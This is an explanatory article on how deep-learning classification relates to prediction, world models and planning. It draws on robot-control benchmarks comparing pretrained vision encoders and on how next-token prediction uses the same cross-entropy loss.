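# How classification in deep learning relates to prediction, world models and planning

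## What recognition, prediction, world models and planning are

In machine learning, classification means assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog" or matching a stretch of sound to a word. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large numbers of examples, had its first famous successes at this task. To act in the world, a robot or a game-playing program also needs some way to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, and to choose among those actions. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how far skill at classification provides a foundation for these other abilities.

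### Four abilities and a closed drawer

Suppose a robot arm with a camera has to fetch a cup from the closed drawer in front of it.

Recognition takes the camera image and returns a name, "drawer". Prediction takes the last few seconds of video and returns the next few. If nobody touches the drawer, the correct prediction is that nothing moves, so a network could predict hours of such footage almost perfectly without representing what happens when someone pulls the handle. To predict the effect of an action, the network needs the action as an input. Given a pull of a certain force, it can then predict that the drawer slides out twenty centimetres, or that it stays shut if it is locked. Planning chains several such predictions together. To get a cup out of the drawer, the robot has to pull the drawer open, reach in and grasp the cup, and the pull is useful only because it makes the grasp possible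 two steps later.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A network might label ten thousand photographs of drawers correctly and contain no usable information about which way drawers slide. A factory arm can open one particular drawer all day by repeating a recorded movement, using software that doesn't label or predict anything.

### How a classifier works

The input is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. The network passes the list through its layers, and each layer combines the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The numbers that come out near the end are called features, and the part of the network that computes them is called the encoder.

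Suppose the encoder ends in just three features, which respond to a horizontal handle, a flat panel and a visible hinge, and that for the robot's camera image their values are 2, 1 and 0. (Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and few have such tidy meanings.) For each category the network holds one weight per feature. Multiplying features by weights and adding up gives the category's score, $z$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

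$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

| Category | Weights | Score $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability | Loss if this label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer | 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| cupboard door | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| shelf | −1, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$, the penalty that training tries to reduce. It is small when the network gives the correct category a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Its slope with respect to each score is the probability the network gave that category, minus 1 if the category is correct. If the right label is "drawer", the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so training pushes the drawer score up and the other two down. Moving the scores by the sizes of these slopes, in those directions, would raise the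 probability of "drawer" from 0.665 to about 0.77. Training changes the scores only indirectly, by working backwards through the layers (backpropagation) to adjust the weights, including those in the encoder, so the features also become useful for telling the categories apart.

The probabilities always add up to 1 over the given options, so a classifier shown a photograph of a refrigerator would still divide all the probability among drawer, door and shelf. The formulas don't depend on what the options are, so the options could also be words or moves in a game.

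### States, actions, rewards and plans

The standard vocabulary for acting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Jessica Hamrick (2019) explains it in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, using the example of a robot arm and some blocks. The same terms apply equally well to the drawer.

- The state $s_t$ is the set of facts at time $t$ that matter for what happens next: how far open the drawer is, whether it is locked, where the cup and the hand are. The robot receives only an observation, $o_t = O(s_t)$, here a camera image in which the cup does not appear.
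- An action $a_t \in A$ is one of the things the robot can do, such as pull, push, reach or grasp.
- The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that measures success, say 1 when the hand closes on the cup and 0 otherwise.
- A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, or a probability for each action.
- A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen and $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the cup in hand on the third action, the closed drawer has a value of 0.81.
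- A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$.

Hamrick uses "recognition" to mean inferring the state from an observation, which involves much more than naming an object. It often requires memory, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. The label "drawer" is one fact about the state, but a controller usually needs other facts more, such as whether the drawer is locked.

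A world model by itself does nothing, as Hamrick points out, because something has to turn its predictions into actions. That something is planning. In its plainest form the program runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and takes the best:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

With four actions and three steps, there are 64 sequences to compare. With ten steps there are more than a million, so practical methods examine only some of them. A value function can estimate the reward that would follow the last step examined, so the method doesn't have to look further ahead. Planning can happen at the moment of decision, as in search, which explicitly expands possible sequences of moves. It can also happen earlier, during training, when a policy learns from experience simulated by a model.

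A program can also choose actions without a model. It can use $Q(s,a)$, a function closely related to the value function that gives the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. If $Q$ is accurate, the program can open the drawer by picking the action with the highest $Q$ in each state, without predicting where the drawer will go. Researchers call this approach model-free, and they call learning $T$ and planning with it model-based.

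The term "world model" has a less settled meaning than the formula suggests. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of video generation, treats predicting a video's next scene as the core task. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics, finds several competing definitions but some agreement that a world model should predict the consequences of actions. *World Models* (2026) proposes separate names for predictive world models, which forecast future states from actions, and generative world simulators, which produce realistic footage but may offer no way to intervene in it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds that a useful model must cover how the environment changes under intervention. Planning needs a model that meets this stricter definition, because a video generator might convincingly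 show a drawer opening but have no input for how hard the robot pulls.

### How recognition came first, and three meanings of "classification"

Recognition became the leading task of deep learning through a dataset and a contest. Fei-Fei Li, now at Stanford, began work on ImageNet in 2006, and it grew to more than 14 million photographs that people had labelled by hand, in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 a yearly contest used 1,000 categories, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted more than fifty participating institutions. Then came the network now known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe 60 million adjustable parameters, 1.3 million training images and a final softmax over 1,000 classes. It almost halved the error rate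 in the 2012 contest, according to Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, in *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture that marked their Turing Award, and computer vision researchers quickly gave up hand-designed features for learned ones. (Some of the same people have since moved on. Fortune (2026) reported that Yann LeCun had left Meta to build world models at his company AMI Labs, and that Li had founded World Labs around a related idea.)

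AlexNet bundled together three things that all go by the name of classification.

One is the labelling task, or recognition training, in which people choose categories and label photographs with them, and the network learns to reproduce the labels. Another is the classification loss, the cross-entropy in the table above, which works for any finite set of options. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that a classifier's outputs can stand for words, places on a Go board "or virtually anything else". Language models use the same loss to predict the next piece of text. The third is the features. An engineer can discard the final scores and the labels and feed the encoder's output to another network, such as one that moves a robot arm.

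Whether classification helps with prediction and planning may depend on whether "classification" refers to the features, the labels or the loss. If a drawer-opening controller works well on features from an ImageNet network, that is evidence that the features are useful, but training on the same photographs without labels might have worked as well. If a policy learns to open drawers from recorded demonstrations, using cross-entropy over a list of possible movements, that is evidence that the loss is useful, since the training uses no human-given object categories.

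So each meaning needs its own experiment. To test the labelling task, researchers can train one encoder with labels and one without, using the same network and images, and compare the controllers built on them. To test the loss, they can keep the data and the network the same and replace cross-entropy with another penalty, such as squared error. To test the features, they can compare a controller on a frozen encoder (one left unchanged after its first training) with a controller that starts from raw pixels. Published experiments often change two of these at once, which makes it harder to tell which change produced the result.

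### What the dispute is about

Almost nobody in this debate claims that naming objects is enough for planning. The disagreement is about what else planning needs, and whether networks trained in roughly the same way as classifiers can supply it.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) sharply distinguishes pattern recognition from model-building. Pattern recognition discovers features shared by situations with the same label or value. In model-building, a learner constructs a causal account of the world and uses it to explain, imagine and plan. The contrast is partly formal. A typical classifier computes $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$, which can't be used on its own to generate new images or answer other questions.

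Lake and colleagues' most testable claim concerns Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo. They conjecture that if the scoring changed but the game otherwise worked the same way, a competent human player would adjust with little or no new learning. They find it hard to imagine how, except by planning with a model that accepts any new reward function. An experimenter can test this on machines by training a model-free and a model-based program on the original score, changing the score, and measuring how much extra play each one needs. If the model-free program recovers just as fast, that would count against the claim. It seems necessary to choose a new scoring rule unlike any in the training set, because a policy that received many different goals as an input during training could switch among them without a model.

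The figures Lake and colleagues had at the time were for a related question, how quickly a network learns new games. One network first learned thirteen Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play for each. It then needed one or two million frames (very roughly five to nine hours) of a new game to reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. In an informal comparison by Lake and colleagues, people needed a few minutes. But people also have years of experience with objects, animals and other games, an objection the paper discusses, so the gap alone does not show that a missing world model is the cause.

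They also concede that pattern recognition can support model-building even if it is not the core of intelligence. Inference in a rich model is slow, but a network can learn to guess its results and so skip most of the computation. A model can also help train a fast model-free policy by generating simulated experience. Two neuroscientists, Kriegeskorte and Mok (2017), replied in *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains* that pattern recognition is a "natural first step" and an essential component. They agree that people understand scenes through dynamic models of the world, but object that structured cognitive models, though they need little data, require unrealistic amounts of computation and do not always scale to complex real-world problems.

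The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche divides the field similarly, between fitting functions and using models. His example is a device in which air blown into a balloon raises a lever. Given enough pairs of measurements, one can fit a function from the amount of air to the height of the lever, which is enough for many purposes. But the function cannot predict what happens when somebody pinches the balloon, because it does not represent the mechanism. Darwiche grants that some function could in principle capture any behaviour, but he doubts whether, for demanding tasks, it would be small enough to store and to learn from data. He points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the top Go players, which combined two networks with a search through possible moves. Removing the search and measuring how well a network plays alone is therefore a clean test of his doubt.

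Marcus mainly criticizes how deep learning performs away from its training data. He allows that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any technique but classification. But data are finite, and he expects networks to do well between the examples they trained on and badly beyond them. He expects particular trouble in planning and motor control, where actions have a hierarchical structure and new situations keep turning up. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he called deep learning a tool for "perceptual classification" and argued for hybrids in which explicit symbols handle abstract reasoning. Researchers can test for this weakness by changing the environment slightly after training, which produces distribution shift, and measuring how far performance falls. Marcus cites a deep reinforcement learning program that had learned the brick-breaking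 game Breakout but failed when experimenters moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

That result is evidence of brittleness, but only weak evidence about recognition training, because the program learned from game scores rather than object labels. His other example bears directly on training with labels. Standard image classifiers mistook a school bus lying at an unusual angle for a snowplow.

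Bengio, LeCun and Hinton accept some of the critics' points. They write that deep learning is most successful at perception and other quick, effortless tasks, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls system 1. They say its use for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps (system 2) is "still in its infancy", and that scaling up will not fix every deficiency. Marcus would add symbol manipulation, but they want networks that reason with learned vectors of numbers, because similar vectors lead to similar conclusions. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close together, much of what a network has learned about one day carries over to the other. They also suggest using fast networks to estimate which futures are good or dangerous, and using those estimates to guide a slower search, as the value function does in AlphaGo. This can be tested by running the same search with the same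 computing budget, with and without the network's guidance.

However, the three are unenthusiastic about recognition training in the narrow sense. A label that picks out one of $N$ categories carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that is about ten bits per photograph, far less than the photograph contains. The three therefore favour training a network to fill in hidden or corrupted parts of its input, which requires no labels. Someone could accept their whole case for learned features and still expect human category labels to be a poor way to learn them.

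## How useful image classifiers' features are for controlling a robot

The most direct way to test a classifier's features on a robot is to train a policy on them and measure how often the robot completes its task. Researchers have done this with dozens of encoders. The success rate depends on how the encoder was trained, which layer the features come from, and whether the encoder is trained further along with the policy.

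### How the experiments work

Many current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into small squares called patches and compute a list of features for each one. With 16-pixel patches, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 196 patches, and a medium-sized network computes 768 features for each patch. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as in the photograph, so the size of the output doesn't force the encoder to discard anything.

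In most of the experiments below, the policy learns by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded demonstrations. The robot, usually simulated, then attempts each task many times from varied starting positions, and the researchers report the percentage of attempts that succeed.

While the policy trains, researchers can either freeze the encoder or fine-tune it, so that the policy's errors also change the encoder's weights. Freezing tests what the features already contain, while fine-tuning tests the weaker requirement that the encoder be a good starting point. The usual baseline is the same network with random initial weights, which has to learn everything from the demonstrations.

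The two largest experiments from 2026 train their policies by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise, and the policy learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement by minimizing squared error. Since the policy doesn't learn its movements through cross-entropy, these results are evidence about features but only very weak evidence about the classification loss.

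### What a label leaves out

Suppose one photograph shows a cup 10 cm to the left of the gripper and another shows it 10 cm to the right. Both have the label "cup". The encoder can give the two photographs identical features without any increase in the classification loss, so nothing in that loss rewards keeping the position. (Engineers often crop training photographs at random while leaving the label alone, which positively rewards ignoring it.)

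A policy that receives identical features has to treat the two situations identically. If it outputs a single sideways movement $x$ and trains with squared error, its average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x+10)^2 + (x-10)^2\right] = x^2 + 100$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$. The best available policy therefore reaches for the empty space between the two positions and misses every time. A flow-matching policy can do a little better, because it can produce either of the demonstrated movements at random and be right half the time.

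Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, describe the same conflict: recognition benefits from features that ignore pose and viewpoint, but actions depend on pose. They tested it on MoCo, a method that trains an encoder without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same photograph. Training on copies that differed only in colour produced poor features for control in three of four sets of tasks. Training on copies that differed only in cropping produced features at least as good as any others. This seems to conflict with the simple argument about the cup, since random cropping should teach an encoder to ignore position. Parisi and colleagues suggest that cropping instead teaches the encoder where things are relative to each other, which is closer to the information required to control a gripper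 than their position in the frame.

Although recognition training allows an encoder to lose information about position, some of its layers may still keep it. Parisi and colleagues compared features from the last layer with features from earlier layers, compressed to the same size. For fine physical control, such as turning a pen in a simulated hand, the earlier layers worked better, and policies using them sometimes matched or beat one that received the true state from the simulator. For navigating through rooms, the last layer worked better. Testing only a network's final features may therefore underestimate what it has learned about position.

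Averaging is a more certain way to lose it. Many image classifiers average their features over all positions just before computing the category scores:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of features for patch $i$. Shuffling the patch features leaves $v$ unchanged, so any information $v$ contains about position must come from the individual patches' features. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million photographs. When they replaced the features of its 256 patches with their average and retrained the policy, success on twelve kitchen tasks fell from 32.28% to 9.94%. With its successor, DINOv3, success fell from 31.22% to 6.44%. Neither encoder was trained on category labels, so these drops come from the averaging. Older comparisons that gave the policy one averaged list of features per image may have underrated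 every encoder they tested.

Averaging is a problem because it weights every patch equally. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reduced 256 patches to 48 lists of features per camera, but each list was a weighted average whose weights the policy learned and could vary with the instruction. Such an average can give most of its weight to the handle of the relevant cup. On the 40 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, this version succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a version that received all the patches. Most of the gain came from ten tasks that share a scene and differ only in the instruction, where success rose from 55.8% to 95.8%.

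### Twenty encoders with the same policy design

HIVE-Bench is the broadest of these comparisons. It has 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots that receive images only from cameras on their own bodies. Twelve tasks come from RoboCasa-GR1, in which a humanoid with a head camera moves food and containers around a kitchen. The other twelve come from RoboTwin 2.0, in which two arms with grippers do tasks such as opening a laptop or handing over a block, with random clutter, lighting and textures.

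Liang and colleagues trained a policy of the same design on each of 20 frozen encoders, once for the kitchen suite and once for the tabletop suite. Every policy had the same number of training updates and the same demonstrations (1,000 per kitchen task and 500 per tabletop task), and received an instruction saying which of the twelve tasks to do. Each policy then attempted each task 150 times. Some of the results follow.

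| Encoder | How it trained | RoboCasa success (%) | RoboTwin success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | predicting depth, 3D points and camera position | 35.39 | 50.00 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million photographs, no labels | 32.28 | 49.39 |
| SigLIP2 | matching images to captions, plus filling in hidden parts | 29.11 | 44.22 |
| MAE | 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, filling in hidden parts, no labels | 25.28 | 26.67 |
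| Theia | the same photographs, imitating three other encoders | 24.83 | 43.83 |
| Qwen3-VL | next-token prediction on text and images | 19.56 | 51.44 |
| SPA | reconstructing 3D scenes | 16.50 | 12.33 |
| ViT | 14 million ImageNet photographs with labels | 13.67 | 18.61 |
| CLIP | matching 400 million images to captions | 11.44 | 21.33 |

The label-trained ViT tied for eighteenth place on RoboCasa and came nineteenth on RoboTwin. On the kitchen task of putting a can in a drawer and closing the drawer, the success rate was 21.3% with the label-trained ViT, 37.3% with DINOv2, and 64.0% with C-RADIOv4, an encoder trained to imitate several others.

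Labels may not explain the whole gap between the ViT and DINOv2, because DINOv2 also trained on about ten times as many photographs. MAE is a better comparison because it is the same size as the ViT and trained without labels on far fewer photographs, all from ImageNet. It still beat the ViT by 11.6 points on RoboCasa and 8.1 on RoboTwin. A lack of photographs can't explain why the ViT did worse than MAE, although their training recipes differ in other ways besides labels.

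CLIP's low scores suggest that human categories may not be the real problem, since CLIP never trained on a fixed list of them. Like recognition training, though, its objective uses a single summary of the whole image, which it compares with a caption, so it does little to reward features that record where things are. SigLIP, which also matches images to captions, scored 13.67% and 28.39%. SigLIP2 adds objectives that involve hidden parts of the image, among other changes, and scored far higher on both suites. The objective may therefore need to reward detail in individual patches, whoever or whatever supplies the targets. This pattern is loose, however, because SPA has a thoroughly spatial objective and came last on RoboTwin.

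The study's evidence on the ViT is limited in several ways. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. Liang and colleagues repeated the RoboCasa training three times for four encoders, and their ranking stayed the same. However, DINOv2 ranged from 28.22% to 32.28%, and its headline score is the best of its three runs. Even its worst run scored more than double the ViT's result. The study tested the ViT in only one run, only as a frozen encoder, and only with features from its final layer. For two of the models based on Qwen3-VL, switching to an earlier layer added 8 to 11 points on RoboCasa but almost nothing on RoboTwin. An earlier layer might well help the ViT too, since a classifier's last layer is closest to the labels.

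A small test on a physical robot produced the same ranking as both simulations. The robot had three tasks, which were to open a drawer and put a cube inside, move two cubes to a plate, and grasp a stick. With 100 attempts at each task, DINOv2 succeeded in an average of 49.67% of attempts, DINOv3 in 41.00% and CLIP in 17.00%. On the drawer task alone, they succeeded 42, 32 and 17 times. The test did not include an encoder trained on labels.

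### Whether good recognisers make good controllers

A separate question is whether features that are good for recognition, however the encoder learned them, are also good for control. Researchers usually measure how good features are for recognition with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train only one layer of category weights on top of it, and record the accuracy on ImageNet.

Nine of the encoders in HIVE-Bench had published scores on this test under the same protocol. Liang and colleagues compared the encoders' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by robot success, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 on RoboCasa and 0.38 on RoboTwin. With only nine encoders, chance could plausibly explain a correlation below roughly 0.7, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate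 relationship. Nine other published scores, for tasks such as estimating depth and outlining objects, correlated no better with robot success.

Comparing encoders from the same family gives stronger evidence. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 of the same size by 1.65 to 6.37 points on ADE20k, which requires assigning a category to each pixel, but does worse on robot tasks, by 1.06 to 8.56 points on RoboCasa and about 19 to 22 on RoboTwin. So recognizing more accurately what is at each place in an image does not guarantee better control.

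Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, looked for a better predictor of success and tested how well the state can be decoded from the features. The true state is available in simulation, so they could train a single linear layer on frozen features to predict each object's position, orientation, size and material, along with the lighting and the robot's own pose. To specify an object, they drew a box around it and averaged the features inside. They did this for nine encoders, trained a policy on each, and compared the decoding scores with the success rates in four simulated settings. They also tried ImageNet accuracy and several other measures as predictors. The table gives Pearson correlations with success.

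| Setting | ImageNet accuracy | Preference for shape over texture | State decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.587 | −0.905 | 0.691 |
| RoboCasa | 0.242 | −0.291 | 0.760 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | −0.660 | 0.633 | 0.871 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | −0.250 | 0.286 | 0.688 |
| Average | −0.020 | −0.069 | 0.753 |

The average for ImageNet accuracy is about zero, but results differed greatly between settings. In MetaWorld, more accurate encoders tended to do better at control, and encoders trained on ImageNet labels were among the strong ones. Dong and colleagues think this is because MetaWorld's cartoonish images differ so much from the web photographs used to train CLIP and DINOv2. In the Google robot setting, more accurate encoders tended to do worse. These figures are noisy because they come from only nine encoders, but it seems clear that ImageNet accuracy is an unreliable way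 to choose an encoder.

State decoding's probe trains on images from the simulator in which the policy will work, but that alone doesn't seem to explain why its scores correlate better with success. The tests of outlining objects and estimating depth also used images from the simulators, and their correlations with success averaged −0.042 and −0.071. Dong and colleagues also tested five of the encoders on a real arm in two tasks, and decoding scores from the simulator still correlated strongly with success.

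HIVE-Bench offers weaker support. Among the vision encoders, larger errors in decoding the robot's own state went with lower success (correlations of −0.39 on RoboCasa and −0.62 on RoboTwin), but neither correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tried. The clearest predictor of success on RoboTwin was the error in inferring the robot's movement from two images taken 16 steps apart (correlation of −0.75). Even this measure was a poor guide for choosing an encoder on RoboCasa, where the best of the five encoders with the lowest error performed worse than the expected best of five picked at random.

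*For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about recognition. Hu and colleagues tested 14 frozen encoders on 21 tasks and report that classification accuracy has substantial predictive power for control, at least when each image is classified by the labels of the images with the most similar features. HIVE-Bench also used a nearest-neighbour score but found correlations of only 0.02 and 0.35. The two studies used different encoders, tasks and ways of training the policy, any of which could explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues found that the ranking of encoders depends on how the policy learns. With reinforcement learning, the ranking changed even between repeated runs, and one encoder's success rate moved by around 25 points. None of the 14 encoders had been trained on a fixed set of category labels, so the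 study relates control to how well features support recognition but does not test the effect of training for recognition.

The middle column of the table concerns a known weakness of recognition training. A network can reach the right label through any cue that accompanies it in the training photographs, so it might identify cows partly by the grass around them. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" for this in 2020. Geirhos and others had reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. They tend to label a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant". Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal this, because an object's outline and texture nearly always indicate the same label in them.

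Dong and colleagues found no consistent link between an encoder's preference for shape over texture and how well a robot using it performs. Among their encoders, which include CLIP and DINOv2, a stronger preference for shape went with better control in both SimplerEnv settings but much worse control in MetaWorld. Correcting a preference for texture may therefore matter less for control than one would expect, given that a robot has to close its fingers around a shape, or its effect may depend on how realistic the images are.

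Policies can learn shortcuts too. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction from their policy, success on RoboTwin rose by about 2.7 points, because each RoboTwin scene shows which task to do. On the ten LIBERO tasks that share a scene, success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about the same as picking a task at random. A policy that ignored its instructions could therefore score very well on RoboTwin.

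### What pretraining adds, frozen and fine-tuned

Even features trained on labels can be much better than no pretraining. Parisi and colleagues trained policies in simulation for navigation and for controlling hands, walking figures and a kitchen robot, using frozen encoders that had not been trained on images from the simulators. With the few demonstrations available (25 to 100 per task outside navigation), every pretrained encoder beat a network that learned to process images from scratch. Further training on images from the simulators was no better than training on ImageNet.

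Their study also comes close to an ideal test of labels, because it includes two networks of the same type, both trained on ImageNet photographs, one with labels and one without them, using MoCo. The MoCo network did better on average, although no encoder was best in every case. Together with the results for MAE and the ViT, this is fairly good evidence that category labels don't make frozen features more useful for control, and probably make them less useful.

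The results are less simple when the encoder is fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues varied only the encoder in a small policy of 48.9 million parameters. In every row of this table except the last, the encoder continued to train with the policy.

| Encoder and initial weights | All LIBERO tasks (%) | Ten tasks sharing a scene (%) | Other thirty tasks (%) | Action probe, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, random | 82.1 | 72.8 | 85.2 | 0.54 |
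| ResNet-34, ImageNet labels | 74.5 | 37.0 | 87.0 | 0.73 |
| ViT, random | 78.1 | 86.0 | 75.5 | 0.59 |
| ViT, DINOv2 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 97.3 | 0.81 |
| ViT, DINOv2, frozen | 77.2 | | | 0.24 |

The DINOv2 encoder helped a lot when it was fine-tuned, but when frozen it did only about as well as the same network starting from random weights. The last column shows how well a small network could predict the demonstrated actions from the image features in a separate test, where 1 is a perfect score. Freezing the encoder lowered that score from 0.81 to 0.24.

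These figures are for an encoder trained without labels. The study's label-trained encoder is an older type of network, the ResNet-34, and starting it from ImageNet weights instead of random ones lowered its average success by 7.6 points. The whole loss came from the ten tasks that share a scene. On the other thirty, the label-trained network did slightly better than the random one. Chen and colleagues say that the label-trained network captured which task to do (a classifier attached to the policy identified the task every time) but not the fine visual detail needed to do it. Their probe makes this explanation doubtful, because actions were easier to predict from the label-trained features than from the random network's features. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck. The study did not include a label-trained ViT, and Chen and colleagues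 acknowledge that this control is missing.

HIVE-Bench found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning DINOv2, only 2.2 points on RoboTwin. The part of the policy that generates actions was far bigger there, with at least 138 million parameters, so it could perhaps do for itself some of the work that a small policy needs the encoder to do. Other encoders gained a great deal. VGGT-Ω went from 50.00% to 76.06% and DINOv3 from 30.44% to 48.61%. The frozen scores of DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP2 were spread over 19 points, but after fine-tuning all three were within about 3 points of each other. This is a reason to be careful with the ViT's 18.61%, as some of its deficit might disappear in the same way. (Freezing still has its uses. A world model that predicts future features, for example, is easier to train if the features don't keep changing.)

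Dong and colleagues report that a fine-tuned label-trained ViT succeeded 68.3% of the time in MetaWorld. That was slightly better than two encoders trained without labels, MoCo (67.1%) and MAE (64.8%), but well below CLIP (76.5%) and DINOv2 (76.7%). So label training was no longer at a disadvantage to MAE in MetaWorld, the one setting where ImageNet-trained encoders also did well when frozen.

The experimenters then trained each encoder to also predict the simulator's true state during fine-tuning. Success rose for all five, by 5.7 points for the label-trained ViT and by between 2.8 and 7.2 for the others. This is better evidence that information about the state is useful for control than the correlations are, because the experimenters changed the training and success changed with it. The method relies on exact positions and orientations, which a simulator supplies automatically but which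 are hard to obtain for a real kitchen.

A robot can learn features that are useful for recognition from touching things. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues reported in *The Curious Robot* (2016) that a network trained on a robot's pushes, pokes and grasps then classified images better than a network without earlier training.

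## Predicting what comes next as a classification problem

MAE could learn its features without labels because the hidden parts of each photograph served as the correct answers. Predicting the next item in a sequence also needs no labels, because the sequence already contains that item. Language models and some video generators learn this way, with the same cross-entropy loss as an image classifier.

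### The next item as the label

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The network is a classifier with one category for each token in the vocabulary, and the correct category is the token that comes next. The labels are the input shifted by one place, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains, so nobody has to write them. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 999 labelled examples.

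Together, these small classifications give a probability for the whole sequence, by the chain rule:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the text is "the drawer opened", with a start marker in front so that the network also predicts the first word.

| Tokens so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | the | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| the | drawer | 0.2 | 1.61 |
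| the drawer | opened | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Whole sequence | | 0.04 | 3.22 |

The sum of the token losses, 3.22, is the negative logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, $-\ln 0.04$. Reducing the average loss per token is therefore the same as making the training texts more probable. To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

A context can have more than one correct answer. If "the drawer" occurs four times in the training text, followed three times by "opened" and once by "jammed", the average loss is lowest (0.56) when the network gives "opened" a probability of 0.75 and "jammed" 0.25. Giving them 0.99 and 0.01 would raise the average to 1.16, because the loss on "jammed" would be so high. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) treats such a context as a single example with a "soft" label, which consists of the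 proportions in the data. The entropy of those proportions, 0.56 here, is the lowest average loss any network can reach on that context. A network therefore minimizes the loss by learning how often each continuation occurs, although each occurrence of the context shows only one.

The loss is the same as in recognition training, but the task is different. An encoder trained on ImageNet labels can ignore whether a cup is on the left or right of the image. If the network has to predict the next video frame, the cup's position changes the correct answer.

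The answers also contain far more information than the roughly ten bits of an ImageNet label. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) trained networks to predict small photographs one colour value at a time. Their best network needed 3.00 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, or more than 9,000 bits per picture. Much of that is presumably texture and noise that a robot doesn't need, which is part of LeCun's case against predicting pixels.

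### Why a finite list of options helps

If a ball hits a peg and bounces left (−1) or right (+1) with equal chance, a network that outputs a single number and trains with squared error learns to predict 0, where the ball never goes, just as the robot hand reached between two possible cups. Absolute error doesn't solve this, because every prediction between −1 and 1, including 0, then has the same average error.

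In video, this averaging appears as blur. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) trained networks to predict the next frame from the previous four. It measured how closely the moving parts of the predicted frame matched the real one in 378 test videos, using a ratio in decibels that is higher for better matches. The main network scored 27.6 when trained with squared error, which was worse than the 28.6 from repeating the last frame. Two frames ahead, the gap was wider, with 22.5 for the network and 26.3 for repeating the last frame.

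Part of their remedy was a second network that learned to classify sequences as real or generated. The predictor learned to produce frames that this network would label as real. With an added penalty for blurred edges and some training on larger patches, the next-frame score rose to 31.5.

A more direct remedy is to treat the positions as categories. With the options −1, 0 and +1, cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the real outcomes, −1 and +1, and none to 0, which is impossible. The program can then sample one of the two outcomes, or a planner can consider each in turn.

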